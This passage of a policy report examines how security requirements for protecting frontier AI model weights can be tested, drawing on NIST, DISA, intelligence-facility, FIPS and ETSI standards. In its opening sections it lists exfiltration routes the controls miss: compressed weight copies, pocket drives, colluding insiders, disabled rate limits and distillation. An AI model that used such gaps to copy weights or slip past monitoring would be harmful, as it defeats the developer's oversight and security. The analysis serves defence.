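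A thief may not need the whole file, though. If the developer stores each weight as a 16-bit number, an intruder could round the weights to 4 bits and get a copy a quarter of the size, usually with some loss of quality. Sending out that copy would take about 23 days, less time than security staff took to find the last intruder. To make the theft take 90 days, the developer would have to base its limit on the smallest copy worth stealing. For a 250-gigabyte copy, the limit would be about 0.26 megabits a second. A thief could also train a smaller model on the public product's answers without taking the weights.

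The test also doesn't cover physical media. A 1-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and an employee could fill it in about 17 minutes at 1 gigabyte a second.

Insiders could also get around these controls. Two of the 12 people on the list could approve each other's access, and an administrator who can switch off the data limit would need to do so for only 13 minutes.

The developer should record these gaps next to the result, because a customer could otherwise easily read "passed" as "nobody can steal the weights". ETSI's standard states that some risk remains in AI systems even after an organisation has applied its controls, and it requires developers to tell system operators about security threats they can't resolve. In the example, a short statement would be enough: "The tests cover theft over the network by outsiders. They do not cover drives carried out of the building, two approved employees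 working together, or compressed copies, which could leave in 23 days."

### Tracing in both directions

A developer with hundreds of controls can lose track of what each one is for. **Traceability** means keeping a record that links each principle to its requirements, controls and tests, so that anyone can follow the links in either direction.

A reader should be able to trace each control to the principle it serves. If the developer makes staff change their passwords every 30 days and nobody can name the threat this addresses, the developer should find a reason or drop the rule. The reader also asks whether the controls under each principle are enough. This is harder, because a long list of controls can still leave a gap. One way to find gaps is to list the routes a thief could take, including those outside the chosen attacker's reach, and check each against the three requirements.

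| Route | Access | Logging | Data rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary engineer's stolen login | Blocks it | Raises an alert | Slows any copy that gets out |
| An approved person's stolen login | Blocks it without a second approval | Records it | Slows any copy that gets out |
| Two approved employees sending the file out over the network | No protection | Records it | Slows it to 93 days |
| Two approved employees carrying out a drive | No protection | Records it | No protection |
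| Training a smaller model on public answers | No protection | No protection | Little effect |

Nothing stops someone from carrying the drive out of the building, and a log entry only helps if someone reads it in time. The developer can add a requirement, such as servers without usable ports for external drives, or accept the risk in writing. Other provisions of ETSI's standard partly cover the last route. One requires developers to apply controls against attacks through the interfaces they offer customers, and another recommends checking whether a model's outputs let users reverse engineer its non-public aspects.

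NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has a method built around such links. Each principle describes an ideal state, which NCSC breaks down into claims that a company should find easy to support with evidence. BSI calls the results "claims trees", which set out the controls that underpin each principle. The method also includes an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. In the example, the developer would have to argue that three controls are enough to protect the weights, and the table shows where that argument fails.

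A complete tree doesn't show that an outsider agreed with the argument. Software developers, for instance, fill in NCSC's *Software Security Code of Practice Self-Assessment Template* themselves, recording their evidence for each principle. An honest developer may still overlook a route that an independent assessor would have spotted.

Pillitteri and Vassilev look for gaps by comparing the controls needed to address a risk with those an organisation already has. For example, they list 11 controls that could help against model poisoning, in which someone deliberately corrupts a model so that it misbehaves. They also point out that organisations don't apply every control to every part of a system. A company may require two-step logins for its email and office software but only a password for a research cluster that holds a copy of the model's weights.

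### Process, configuration and outcome

Requirements differ in what they oblige a company to show, and the differences affect how much a pass is worth.

A process requirement obliges people to do something, such as review the list of approved staff every three months. An assessor can easily check the signed reviews, but a manager could sign all four of the year's reviews in one afternoon just before the assessor arrives.

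A configuration requirement specifies the state a system must be in, such as which accounts have permission to read the weights. This is usually the easiest kind to test, because two assessors who read the same setting should get the same answer, and a script can repeat the check every hour. NIST has a series of publications on automating the assessment of most controls in its catalogue.

An outcome requirement specifies what an attacker must be unable to achieve, or what the defence must achieve, such as keeping the dummy file from leaving too fast. This type of requirement is the most informative about security. In the failed data-rate test, the limiter on the main connection was set correctly, so a check of its configuration would have passed. The assessor found the maintenance link only by trying to get data out.

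Outcome tests are more expensive, though, and can disrupt a working system. Their results also apply only to the days of the test. An engineer might install a new connection the following week, so the developer still needs a process for repeating the test after significant changes, as the Québec control requires. A developer that can afford only one outside assessment a year should use it to try to get data out, and check the settings with its own scripts. A developer that relies on signed reviews alone has very little evidence that its weights are safe.

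### When the test replaces the aim

A common objection is that companies will work to pass the test and forget what it was for. The example developer could do so without anyone acting in bad faith. Its researchers might find the 1-megabit limit unbearable and move a copy of the weights to another cluster, outside the test's scope. The original servers would still pass every year, but the weights would be easier to steal than before the developer had a requirement, because the most useful copy would be on the least protected machines.

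Some people would therefore rely less on fixed requirements. BSI says one aim of NCSC's method is to remove inflexible, prescriptive requirements that create barriers for new technology. RISCS's *Assurance by Principle* (2023), a British policy report supporting the method, looks forward to security decisions based on "explicit, goal-based assurance arguments". A company would have to explain how its evidence supports the aim, and it would find the researchers' second cluster hard to explain.

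Someone has to judge the explanation, and competent assessors can disagree about it. Under a voluntary commitment, the company often chooses the assessor, so it can look for one who is easily persuaded. A fixed limit of 450 megabytes an hour is crude, but even a friendly assessor would have to lie to pass a result of 3.45 gigabytes.

A broader outcome test deals with much of the problem. The developer could hire a team of attackers, give them one employee's login and six weeks, and plant dummy weight files wherever it keeps real ones. The team would succeed if it got a complete dummy file out by any route. An unprotected research cluster would be one of the first places the team looked, even if the other tests did not cover it.

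The written statement of remaining risk also helps, because a developer that has to list every place where it keeps weights and mark the ones nobody tested must disclose the second cluster. Customers can then ask about it, and next year's assessor knows where to start. A company could try to protect itself by writing vaguely that no system is perfectly secure, so the developer should be required to name routes and, where possible, give numbers, such as the 23 days for a compressed copy.

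Neither measure removes the problem entirely. If six hired specialists fail to steal a file in six weeks, that shows little about what a state could do with a thousand people and several years. A single pass also means less when results vary between runs, as they often do in tests of a model's behaviour. For access, logging and data rates, however, the risk of gaming is better handled by testing more routes and stating the gaps than by going back to "proportionate protections". The developer in the example could have claimed to have those with the maintenance link still open.

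## How government security standards pair general rules with technical guides

The US government already has several standards that pair general rules with technical guides, covering office computers, encryption products and the rooms where officials read secret intelligence. They differ in how much the general rules specify and who writes the tests. Frontier developers could use some of them unchanged, because the servers that hold model weights run ordinary operating systems.

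### A login rule with blanks

NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, includes one that limits password guessing. As reproduced in Aerospace Corporation's *AC-7*, the control requires an organisation to limit consecutive failed logins to an "organization-defined number" within an "organization-defined time period". When a user exceeds that limit, the organisation must lock the account, delay the next attempt or take another action of its choice.

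Organisations fill in the blanks differently. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AC-7 Unsuccessful Login Attempts* sets the limit at ten failed logins. The FBI's policy for criminal justice data, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-7 Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, allows five within 15 minutes and then requires the account to stay locked until an administrator releases it.

NIST had a reason to leave the number open. In its notes on the control, copied in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, NIST warns that lockouts can lead to denial of service. For example, anyone who knows a doctor's username could type wrong passwords until the hospital's system locked the doctor out. A hospital might prefer a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that stops automated guessing, and NIST lists this as an option.

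The companion volume, SP 800-53A, contains the assessment procedures. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), the draft of the current edition, built the values an organisation sets into the statements that an assessor judges. At the Texas university, the assessor would therefore determine whether the system enforces a limit of ten failed logins. The assessor could examine the settings, interview an administrator, or test the control by entering wrong passwords until the account locks. A system that locks at the tenth failure would pass at the university but fail under the FBI's policy.

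Some controls give an assessor fewer ways to check compliance. For the control on policies for buying systems and services, a handbook available from O'Reilly lists documents to examine and staff to interview, but nothing to test. The assessor therefore has to rely on the interviews to find out whether staff follow a well-written policy.

According to Pillitteri, who wrote NIST's summary of the final edition, organisations can easily tailor the procedures to their risk tolerance and can carry them out themselves. This makes the pair useful to almost any organisation.

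NIST's draft describes an assessment as checking whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". The White House Accord uses only "operating as intended". An assessor who followed NIST's wording could object that a limit of 10,000 login attempts doesn't keep out people guessing passwords, even if the system enforces it perfectly.

### The same rule on one operating system

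The US Defense Department sets the details that general security rules leave open. Its Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) publishes Security Requirements Guides, each for a type of technology, and Security Technical Implementation Guides, each for a single product. The requirements guide for operating systems sets a limit of three consecutive failed logins in 15 minutes. Its check, copied in STIG Viewer's *The operating system must enforce the limit of three consecutive invalid logon* (2024), is to verify that the operating system enforces this limit. If it doesn't, the result is a "finding", the department's term for a failed check. The assessor still has to work out how to verify this on a particular machine.

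The guide for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, an operating system for servers, gives the exact steps. According to STIG Viewer's *RHEL 9 must automatically lock an account when three unsuccessful logon attempts* (2025), the assessor runs a command that displays one line of a settings file. The line should read "fail_interval = 900", since 900 seconds is 15 minutes. A higher number, a zero or a missing line is a medium-severity finding. The entry ends with fix text, the steps an administrator takes to correct the setting. Both guides also give the identifier CCI-000044, which links the rule to NIST's catalogue, so a reader can trace the setting back to the general control.

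This precision makes the product guides long. The September 2025 edition of the requirements guide for operating systems has 203 items, and the May 2025 edition of the Red Hat guide has 450, according to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*.

A precise check can also be wrong. The Red Hat setting defines the period within which failed logins count towards a lockout, and the guide accepts 900 seconds "or less", but a shorter period is weaker. If an administrator sets it to 60 seconds, the machine passes the check, but the account locks only after three failures within a minute, rather than within 15 minutes. A program that guesses twice a minute would never trigger the lock and could try a million common passwords in less than a year. With a 15-minute period, it could make only 192 guesses a day without triggering the lock, and the same list would take about 14 years.

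Red Hat's *Differences between CIS benchmarks and SCAP Security Guide rules* explains that DISA's guides require explicit settings, while those of the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, might accept a system's defaults. A server that locks accounts correctly by default can therefore fail DISA's check because the setting is missing from its configuration file.

### Vendors who write their own tests

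Software vendors usually write DISA's product guides because they know their products best, according to MITRE's *Security Technical Implementation Guides*. Vendors also have an interest in writing tests that their products can easily pass, but the procedure in DISA's *Vendor STIG Process Guide* (2025) limits how far they can act on it.

DISA supplies a template containing the requirements, which the vendor may not change. For each requirement, the vendor states whether administrators can configure the product to comply, whether it always complies, whether it can't comply, or whether the requirement doesn't apply. A vendor that claims its product always complies has to supply evidence, such as a test report, and can't use blog posts or emails for this.

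DISA also requires the wording "must" instead of "should". Requirements use "must be configured to" instead of "must be capable of", because a product may have a safety feature that nobody has switched on. Each check gives exact steps and ends by defining what counts as a finding. DISA's experts then test the guide on the actual product to see whether the checks separate compliant machines from non-compliant ones and whether the fixes work.

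If a product can't meet a requirement, the requirement stays in the template and the vendor records the failure. The vendor can describe measures that reduce the risk, but must rate the severity without counting them. The highest of the three severity categories is for weaknesses whose exploitation would "directly and immediately" cause a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity. Officials use these recorded failures when deciding whether a system that includes the product is safe enough.

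An AI developer could write a technical guide for its own systems on the same terms. It would need an outside body to own the template and test the checks, but the White House Accord does not provide for either.

DISA also has to keep hundreds of checks up to date. Its *April 2025 STIGs To Be Released* (2025) raises several requirements to the highest severity and corrects file locations in others. Its *July 2025 STIGs to Be Released* (2025) removes a requirement for one make of network switch and begins to retire the guide for an old version of Apple's iOS. Both lists change an automated check for Ubuntu Linux on how many sessions a user may have open at once. DISA loosened the check in April because it had required a particular word in the settings, then extended it in July to more files that could contain the setting. An assessor who used the March version might have failed a machine over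 the wording of its settings, so a test result should state which version the assessor used.

### A room that has to notice intruders

US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive information in secure rooms called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). Intelligence Community Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires all SCIFs to meet uniform security requirements. An official must accredit each room before anyone uses it for this information. ODNI's supporting standard, *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), adds that the alarm system must "detect attempted or actual unauthorized human entry".

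The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) turns this rule into a walking test. A tester takes four steps of about 30 inches each, at one step per second, then stops for three to five seconds before taking another four. The tester repeats this throughout the room and from different directions. The alarm must go off in at least three of every four consecutive trials. Testers run the test before the room is accredited and every six months afterwards.

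An extremely sensitive alarm would pass this test, but staff would soon ignore it. The specification therefore also allows no more than one false alarm every 30 days in each section of the system. If there are more, someone must find the cause and fix it. Similarly, automatic door controls may have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of admitting an unauthorised person and a 1 in 1,000 chance of rejecting an authorised one. A promise to monitor AI models needs both kinds of limit, because a monitor that flags everything would catch every incident but produce more alerts than anyone could read.

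If a building cannot follow the specification exactly, the accrediting official may approve a non-standard method that protects the room at least as well. If no such method exists, the agency needs a waiver, and its request must state the remaining risk and when the room is likely to meet the standard. The head of the agency can delegate the power to grant waivers, but not to the official who accredits the rooms.

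Other intelligence agencies must accept a room that was accredited without a waiver, which saves them from inspecting it again, but they can refuse a room that falls short of the standard. An agency needs a waiver even to *exceed* the standard, and must document a risk that justifies the extra protection. This makes it harder for a cautious official to impose stricter rules on one contractor than other agencies would.

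The specification has been revised when it proved impractical. A 2012 revision relabelled the wall drawings as "suggested", so that builders could use other designs, and dropped an encryption standard that commercial alarm systems couldn't meet. In 2025, ODNI updated the directive to deal with radio-frequency and electromagnetic threats. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) calls this the largest change to the standards in 15 years, so some details of the 2010 and 2021 texts may no longer apply.

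### An encryption product in a laboratory

FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and stores the keys. It takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, and its tests from a companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759. According to ISO/IEC (2025), the tests are meant to be highly objective and consistent between laboratories. *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020) sets out the changes the US programme makes to these tests.

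One requirement is that a module can erase its secret keys. A laboratory could test this by encrypting a message, giving the command to erase the key, and then trying to decrypt the message with the module. The module fails the test if it can still decrypt the message.

Accredited independent laboratories test the module and send their reports to a validation programme run by NIST and its Canadian counterpart, which decides whether to validate it. This means neither the vendor nor the laboratory it pays decides whether the module passes. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, the company chooses its auditor and no outside body reviews the auditor's work.

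Federal agencies may buy only validated modules, according to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*. Purchasing schemes such as FedRAMP and CMMC help enforce this rule. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2024) provides for revoking a validation or moving it to a historical list. Agencies can't make new purchases of a module that has lost its active status.

The two layers aren't always updated together. ISO/IEC published a new edition of the tests in February 2025, but Keyfactor describes FIPS 140-3 as aligned with the 2012 requirements and the 2017 tests. Vendors benefit because they don't have to start again in the middle of a validation, but a laboratory may spend years testing against an edition that ISO/IEC has replaced.

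### Judging outcomes with fewer fixed tests

Britain's Cyber Assessment Framework, written by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), leaves more to the assessor's judgement. It is for organisations that run essential services, such as power and water companies. Professional Security reports that GovAssure, a government assurance scheme, and nearly all British cyber regulators now use it.

The framework lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve, each with indicators of good practice. These help an assessor decide whether the organisation has achieved the outcome, not achieved it or, in some cases, partly achieved it. For logins, the assessor would judge whether the organisation reliably keeps unauthorised people out. A limit on failed password attempts would count in its favour, as would replacing passwords with physical security keys. An organisation that had switched to keys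 might not need the limit, but an assessor using DISA's Red Hat guide would probably still record a finding if the configuration line that sets it were missing.

This flexibility makes it easier to cover new threats. Version 4.0 adds sections on attackers' methods and motives and on secure software development, and covers more AI-related risks. These additions did not require writing hundreds of checks for particular products.

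Competent assessors can disagree under this approach, as they can under NCSC's claims method. A regulator can manage this problem by training its assessors and reviewing their decisions. Most voluntary AI commitments have no regulator, so the approach suits them poorly. It may still be the only practical one for questions where nobody yet knows the right setting, such as whether a developer can tell when a model is hiding its abilities.

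### What the documents depend on

These documents would achieve much less without people who have the power to enforce them. The most important is probably an official who can refuse approval. No one can use a secure room for the information it was built to hold until an official accredits it, and ODNI's *ICS 705-2* lets officials withdraw accreditation later. Government computer systems need a similar permission, called an "authority to operate", and so does a secure room's alarm system if an agency wants to run it on a government network.

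Frontier developers can also refuse to run their own systems. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to hold back models whose risks they couldn't keep below their own thresholds. But at OpenAI, for example, the leaders who made the final decision on whether safeguards were sufficient are also responsible for revenue. Directive 705 doesn't let its own accrediting officials grant waivers, even though they gain nothing from selling a product.

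The table compares the US arrangements with the White House Accord, including the dates that its signatories agreed in December 2026.

| Feature | US government standards | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of both layers | NIST, DISA and the intelligence community each maintain a general rule and its guide; FIPS 140-3 relies partly on ISO/IEC | No named owner; the companies agree to meet and establish standards |
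| Version control | Numbered editions, with published lists of changes | No process for revisions; first minimum internal standards due by 31 January 2027 |
| Trained assessors | Accredited laboratories for FIPS 140-3 and official training for secure rooms; NIST's procedures also allow self-assessment | An external auditor, with no required qualifications |
| Official who accepts the remaining risk | A named official; for secure rooms, waivers come from someone other than the accrediting official | A board committee receives reports, with no duty to accept or reject a risk in writing |
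| Power to refuse operation | Officials can withhold or withdraw accreditation, or end a product's eligibility for new federal purchases | Only the company itself |

The companies could copy most of this without a new law. They could appoint an owner for their standards, number the versions, publish the changes and agree on qualifications for auditors. They could also require one named executive to sign for each known risk, and choose someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the release date. It is much harder to give an outside body the power to refuse permission to operate a system through a voluntary agreement, because a company could leave the agreement and ignore the refusal.

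### Breaches, cost and delay

It is difficult to show that this kind of compliance reduces breaches. The standards give instructions, and checking that a machine follows them does not measure whether attacks succeed less often afterwards. Simple comparisons between organisations would also mislead. Defence networks follow strict guides, but they attract more capable attackers than dental practices do. They also employ more people to look for intrusions, so they may report more breaches because they detect more of them. A useful study would follow similar organisations before and after some of them adopted a guide, and have the same outside testers attack all of them.

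The case for individual controls is stronger because it is easier to see how they work. A correctly configured login limit holds an attacker who is guessing passwords to 192 attempts a day on each account, though it does nothing against someone who has already stolen the password. This gives good reason to think that the standards block particular routes of attack, but it doesn't show how many breaches they prevent.

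If an assessor spent five minutes on each of the 450 Red Hat items, one server would take 37.5 hours, or about a working week. Checking thousands of servers by hand would be impractical, so organisations need scripts. NIST describes such automated tests as comparing a system's desired state with its actual state. A script costs money to write, but running it on each additional server costs almost nothing.

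New guides also take time. After DISA decides to proceed, a vendor has up to 90 days to submit a complete draft, which DISA then has to validate on the product. If the resources to develop the guide aren't available at the start, the project moves back by six months. A product could go through several updates in that time. FIPS 140-3 has a related problem, because a validation covers a particular version of a module. A vendor that fixes a security fault has to submit the new version for validation, and until that is complete, an agency may have to choose between a validated module with a known fault and a repaired one without a valid certificate.

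Changing a physical standard can cost far more. According to *Leasing SCIF Space*, Mondaq's copy of the law firm's alert, the 2025 update requires radio-frequency shielding in walls, ceilings and doors, so many existing secure rooms, perhaps most, will need a complete rebuild. The firm advises landlords and contractors on such projects and gives no total cost. The 2010 directive let agencies keep using older rooms until the rooms were due for re-accreditation. If the new version does the same, the costs will be spread over several years.

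### The charge of box-ticking

NIST wrote in a 2021 draft that assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork". DISA's product guides are checklists with pass-or-fail results, and critics of this kind of compliance have a point. A team with 450 items and a deadline will work through the items and may never ask why an old server outside the guide's scope still has access to the same files. If the team sets the period for counting failed logins to 60 seconds, it can mark the item complete and still leave accounts open to someone who guesses passwords slowly.

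The argument for checklists is that many breaches don't require an ingenious attacker. People forget to switch on a lockout or leave an old account active, and they make the same mistakes on the next machine. A checklist catches these mistakes consistently, even when the only person who understands the system is away. It also leaves experts more time for problems that no list covers.

On balance, the argument for precise checklists outweighs the criticism for ordinary computer systems. Critics are right that passing one proves little about whether a system would withstand a determined attacker, which is a reason to hire people to attack it as well. Those testers will learn more if the checklist has already caught basic faults such as missing lockouts. Mistakes in a precise list are also easier to correct. Anyone who knows Red Hat's software can see that "900 or less" should be "900 or more"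 and tell DISA, which can change it in the next release.

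## The European baseline standard for AI security and its guides

ETSI wrote EN 304 223 to cover AI systems as different as a hospital's chatbot, a bank's fraud detector and a frontier model, which run different software and attract different attackers. The standard is therefore general and leaves most of the detail to companion documents. DISA can be more specific, telling an assessor which line of a settings file to read, because every server running Red Hat's operating system has the same file.

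### From advice to a European standard

The text began as advice in the guidelines for secure AI development that Britain's NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, published in November 2023. According to the UK government, 19 international partners endorsed them. The guidelines described good practice at each stage of a system's life, from design to operation. They did not separate essential advice from useful extras, so a company could ignore half of them without clearly failing anything.

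The British government turned this advice into its voluntary code. It consulted on a draft between May and August 2024, and 80% of respondents endorsed the plan. The final code, published in January 2025, has numbered provisions, names the parties responsible and adds a phase for retiring a system.

The provision on cryptographic hashes is firmer but narrower in the code than in the 2023 guidelines. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The 2023 guidelines advised developers to compute and share hashes of their model files as soon as training ends. Under the code, developers "shall release" hashes for the model components they make available to others, which excludes files that never leave the company.

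The UK government added the implementation guide because respondents had asked for more detail. According to its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), a security architect from the IT company Kainos wrote the guide, and officials reviewed each draft. The architect, Sotiropoulos, describes the scenarios in the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* as non-exhaustive.

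Both documents then went to ETSI, which published the code as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025, TR 104 128) followed in May. After a vote by national standards bodies, ETSI adopted the specification as a European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standard.

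The wording of the provisions barely changed through these stages, and the vote gave them more standing without making them more precise. One of the few differences is that developers "may" share a log of changes under the British code and "can" share it under the European standard.

The British code was supposed to change along with the standard. In January 2026, the trade association techUK said in a statement carried by Wired-Gov that the government would soon update the code. As of May, the government's page for the code showed no update since publication.

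### How the standard works

EN 304 223 keeps the code's 13 principles and its five phases, which are secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. ETSI (2025) counted 72 "trackable principles" under them in the earlier specification, and the European standard also has 72 provisions. Fifty-seven of these belong to design and development.

Each provision has a number that shows its place in the standard. Provision 5.2.4-1.2, on hashes, for example, falls under the fourth principle in clause 5.2, which covers secure development. An assessor can therefore write "fails 5.2.4-1.2", and the developer will know exactly which sentence is at issue.

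The standard also assigns duties by role. It recognises developers, system operators, data custodians (who control the data's permissions and integrity), end-users and "affected entities". A company with several roles has to meet the duties of each. The standard defines affected entities as people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems, which looks like a drafting mistake.

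"Shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. ETSI's drafting rules forbid "must" except in direct citation, whereas DISA requires "must" where ETSI uses "shall", with the same meaning. A company that claims to conform has to meet every "shall" that applies to it but can decline recommendations. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only recommendations.

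This difference matters a great deal for monitoring. Under Principle 12, system operators *shall* log system and user actions, but the standard only recommends that they analyse the logs for security breaches and watch for changes in how the system performs. A company could therefore meet every requirement under the principle without reading any of its logs. The standard also recommends, but does not require, that developers repeat their security tests after a major update.

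### Which provisions can a company fail?

An assessor can test the provision on hashes almost as written. They download every model file that the developer supplies to others, calculate each file's hash and compare it with the published one. The developer fails if any hash is missing or doesn't match.

Even this provision leaves some details open. It does not specify a method for calculating the hash, and some older methods are weak enough that an attacker can create two different files with the same hash. It also does not specify where to publish the hashes. If they are on the same server as the files, an intruder who replaces a file can replace its hash too. A frontier developer that only lets customers query its model over the internet may supply no model files to hash.

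Other provisions need numbers before they can be tested. For example, developers and system operators "shall create, test and maintain" an incident management plan. A firm that tested its plan once, three years ago, has arguably complied. If the requirement added "every 12 months, with a simulated theft of model weights", an assessor could ask for the record of the last exercise and check its date.

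Some provisions would still depend on judgement even if numbers were added. One requires developers and system operators to ensure that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Under a literal reading, any system that an attacker has ever tricked would fail. Assessors therefore have to decide how much resistance is reasonable, and they may disagree. The provision on "proportionate" protection for confidential weights has the same problem.

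The table sorts a further sample.

| Provision | A possible check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Testable as written** | | |
| Publish a vulnerability disclosure policy (5.2.2-4) | Find the policy and send in a trial report | Little, apart from what counts as "clear and accessible" |
| Keep non-public training data only in training and development environments (5.2.2-3) | Search the company's other environments for it | Little |
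| **Testable with parameters** | | |
| Log system and user actions (5.4.2-1) | Perform some actions and look for them in the log | Which actions, and how long to keep the records |
| Re-run evaluations on released models before using them (5.2.3-3) | Compare the new results with the published ones | Which evaluations, and how large a difference matters |
| **Matters of judgement** | | |
| Match a system's intended use to the sensitivity of its training data (5.1.2-5) | Read the data custodian's reasons | An agreed way to weigh one against the other |
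| Apply controls in line with corporate risk tolerance (5.1.3-1.3) | Compare the controls with the company's stated tolerance | Any limit on how much risk a company may tolerate |

The last provision gives system operators the most leeway. They can take the cost of a control into account, and they set the tolerance that an assessor would use to judge the result. An operator that writes down a high tolerance for theft can meet the provision with very few controls.

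At least one provision is hard to apply because of its wording. It requires a developer that decides to "transfer or share ownership" of a model to involve the data custodians and "securely dispose of these assets". This makes sense for a company that sells a model outright and has no reason to keep a copy, but a company that shares ownership with a partner presumably wants to keep using the model, so it's unclear what it should dispose of.

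### What the guide adds, and what the assessment is to add

TR 104 128 applies the provisions to four kinds of organisation. The first builds a chatbot on another company's language model, and the second trains an existing model to detect fraud. The third develops a large model and sells access to it, and the fourth is a small organisation that releases a specialised model openly. These scenarios help because the same provision leads to different work in each case. The chatbot builder can't protect weights it doesn't hold, so it should concentrate on what data its staff and customers type in. The small organisation releases its weights openly, but its users need a way to check that their copy is genuine.

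The third scenario is the closest to a frontier developer, but it also covers any ordinary technology company with a commercial language model. Advice that suits both will be modest, and the company has to fill in the values itself.

The guide can't settle a dispute over conformance, because ETSI lists TR 104 128 among the standard's informative references, which may be useful but "are not required for conformance". A developer can conform without following any of the guide's examples, and following them doesn't guarantee that an assessor will be satisfied.

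ETSI describes TS 104 216, the conformance assessment, as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the provisions of EN 304 223. It was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK, and it's unclear whether ETSI has published it since. The platform specification that ETSI issued in May 2026 cites EN 304 223 but does not include TS 104 216 in its references, which is weak evidence that the assessment was not yet out. A company that claims to conform to EN 304 223 without using TS 104 216 is relying on its own or its assessor's reading of the provisions.

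ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), numbered TS 104 008, has a similar title but is a separate specification produced by a different ETSI committee. Citing it does not show that a company meets the 13 principles.

### How ETSI tests consumer devices

ETSI's standard for consumer devices such as cameras and doorbells, EN 303 645, already has an assessment specification, TS 103 701, which TS 104 216 will probably resemble. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* reports that Australia has based mandatory rules on the device standard.

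The process begins with two declarations by the supplier. In the first, the supplier states whether the device supports each provision and gives a reason for treating any provision as inapplicable. The second contains the technical details that a tester needs. For passwords, the supplier lists every way of logging in to the device and explains how the device creates its passwords and what stops someone from guessing them repeatedly.

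The tester then works through a set of test cases for each provision. In conceptual cases, the tester reads the declared design and decides whether it would meet the provision if the supplier built it as described. In functional cases, the tester operates the device to see whether it matches the declaration.

One provision, for example, requires that passwords be unique to each device or chosen by the user once the device leaves its factory state. In the conceptual test, the tester checks whether the declared method gives every camera a different password. In the functional test, if the supplier has declared that the user must choose a password, the tester sets up a camera and tries to use it without choosing one. The tester also looks for undeclared ways of logging in, and a camera with a forgotten maintenance login fails even if all its declared logins meet the requirement.

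Each test case ends with written conditions for a pass, and the tester records a verdict.

The same method would suit much of EN 304 223. For example, one rule allows non-public training data to be present only in training and development environments. A developer would declare its computing environments, what data each one holds and what separates it from the others. In a conceptual test, the assessor would look for gaps in the separation, such as a shared storage drive. In a functional test, the assessor would search a customer-facing environment for samples of the training data and scan the network for undeclared environments. This scan could be the most valuable part, because a large developer may have clusters that its security staff have forgotten.

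An AI developer is harder to test than a camera, though. A laboratory can buy a camera and take it apart, but it needs permission to enter a frontier developer's systems, and the developer has good reasons to limit what outsiders see there. The test results also become outdated faster, because an AI developer may change its servers and internal tools every week, while a camera model may stay on sale for years with the same hardware.

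The supplier's declaration is also only as demanding as the provision behind it. A tester could confirm that a developer's declared protections for its model weights exist, but not that they are enough, because EN 304 223 doesn't specify what kind of attacker they must withstand.

### Firmer rules for the machines underneath

ETSI has been more exact about hardware. Its *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026) covers the servers, chips and basic software that run AI applications in data centres and in smaller sites close to users. ETSI wrote it for the designers of these platforms, so a model developer that rents its computers would mostly rely on its supplier to follow it.

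Several requirements have an obvious test. Platforms shall have a secure boot mechanism, which checks at start-up that nobody has tampered with the system's software. An assessor can load altered software on a test machine and see whether it starts. External debugging ports, which engineers use to inspect a chip's internals, shall be disabled after manufacture. An assessor can plug into one and see whether it responds.

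The specification also prohibits remote access by accounts with root privilege, which gives complete control of the machine. An assessor can try to log in as root from another computer, and if the login succeeds, the system clearly fails. A test procedure would have to settle whether it also fails when an administrator logs in remotely with an ordinary account and then switches to root, as administrators often do.

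Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) lists further services that the platform provides, including encryption keys for each customer and decryption tied to particular hardware. Tying decryption to hardware helps protect model weights from theft, because a thief who copies only the encrypted file can't use it. The thief would have to get the key as well, or copy the weights while a machine has them decrypted.

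The specification is less strict about detecting intruders. It requires ("shall") that log data be protected from unauthorised access, but only recommends ("should") protecting it against later changes, detecting intrusions and monitoring network traffic. A platform could therefore meet every requirement in these clauses and still have no way to detect someone transferring a terabyte of weights out of it.

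In the specification, ETSI recommends that platforms support the baseline requirements in EN 304 223, and it includes an annex that maps one document to the other. A developer could use the mapping to turn a vague duty, such as identifying "appropriate measures" to secure its models, into questions for its cloud provider about boot checks and root logins.

ETSI (2026) has also announced a report on generative AI, TR 104 159, that is meant to be more prescriptive "where necessary". The planned topics include deepfakes, misinformation and copyright. Confidentiality is also included, but most of the topics concern what models produce rather than model theft.

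### A draft with legal weight and a guide without any

Two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting EN 18282 on the cybersecurity of AI systems. It is meant to support Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to resist attempts to alter their behaviour or results. If the European Commission approves the finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

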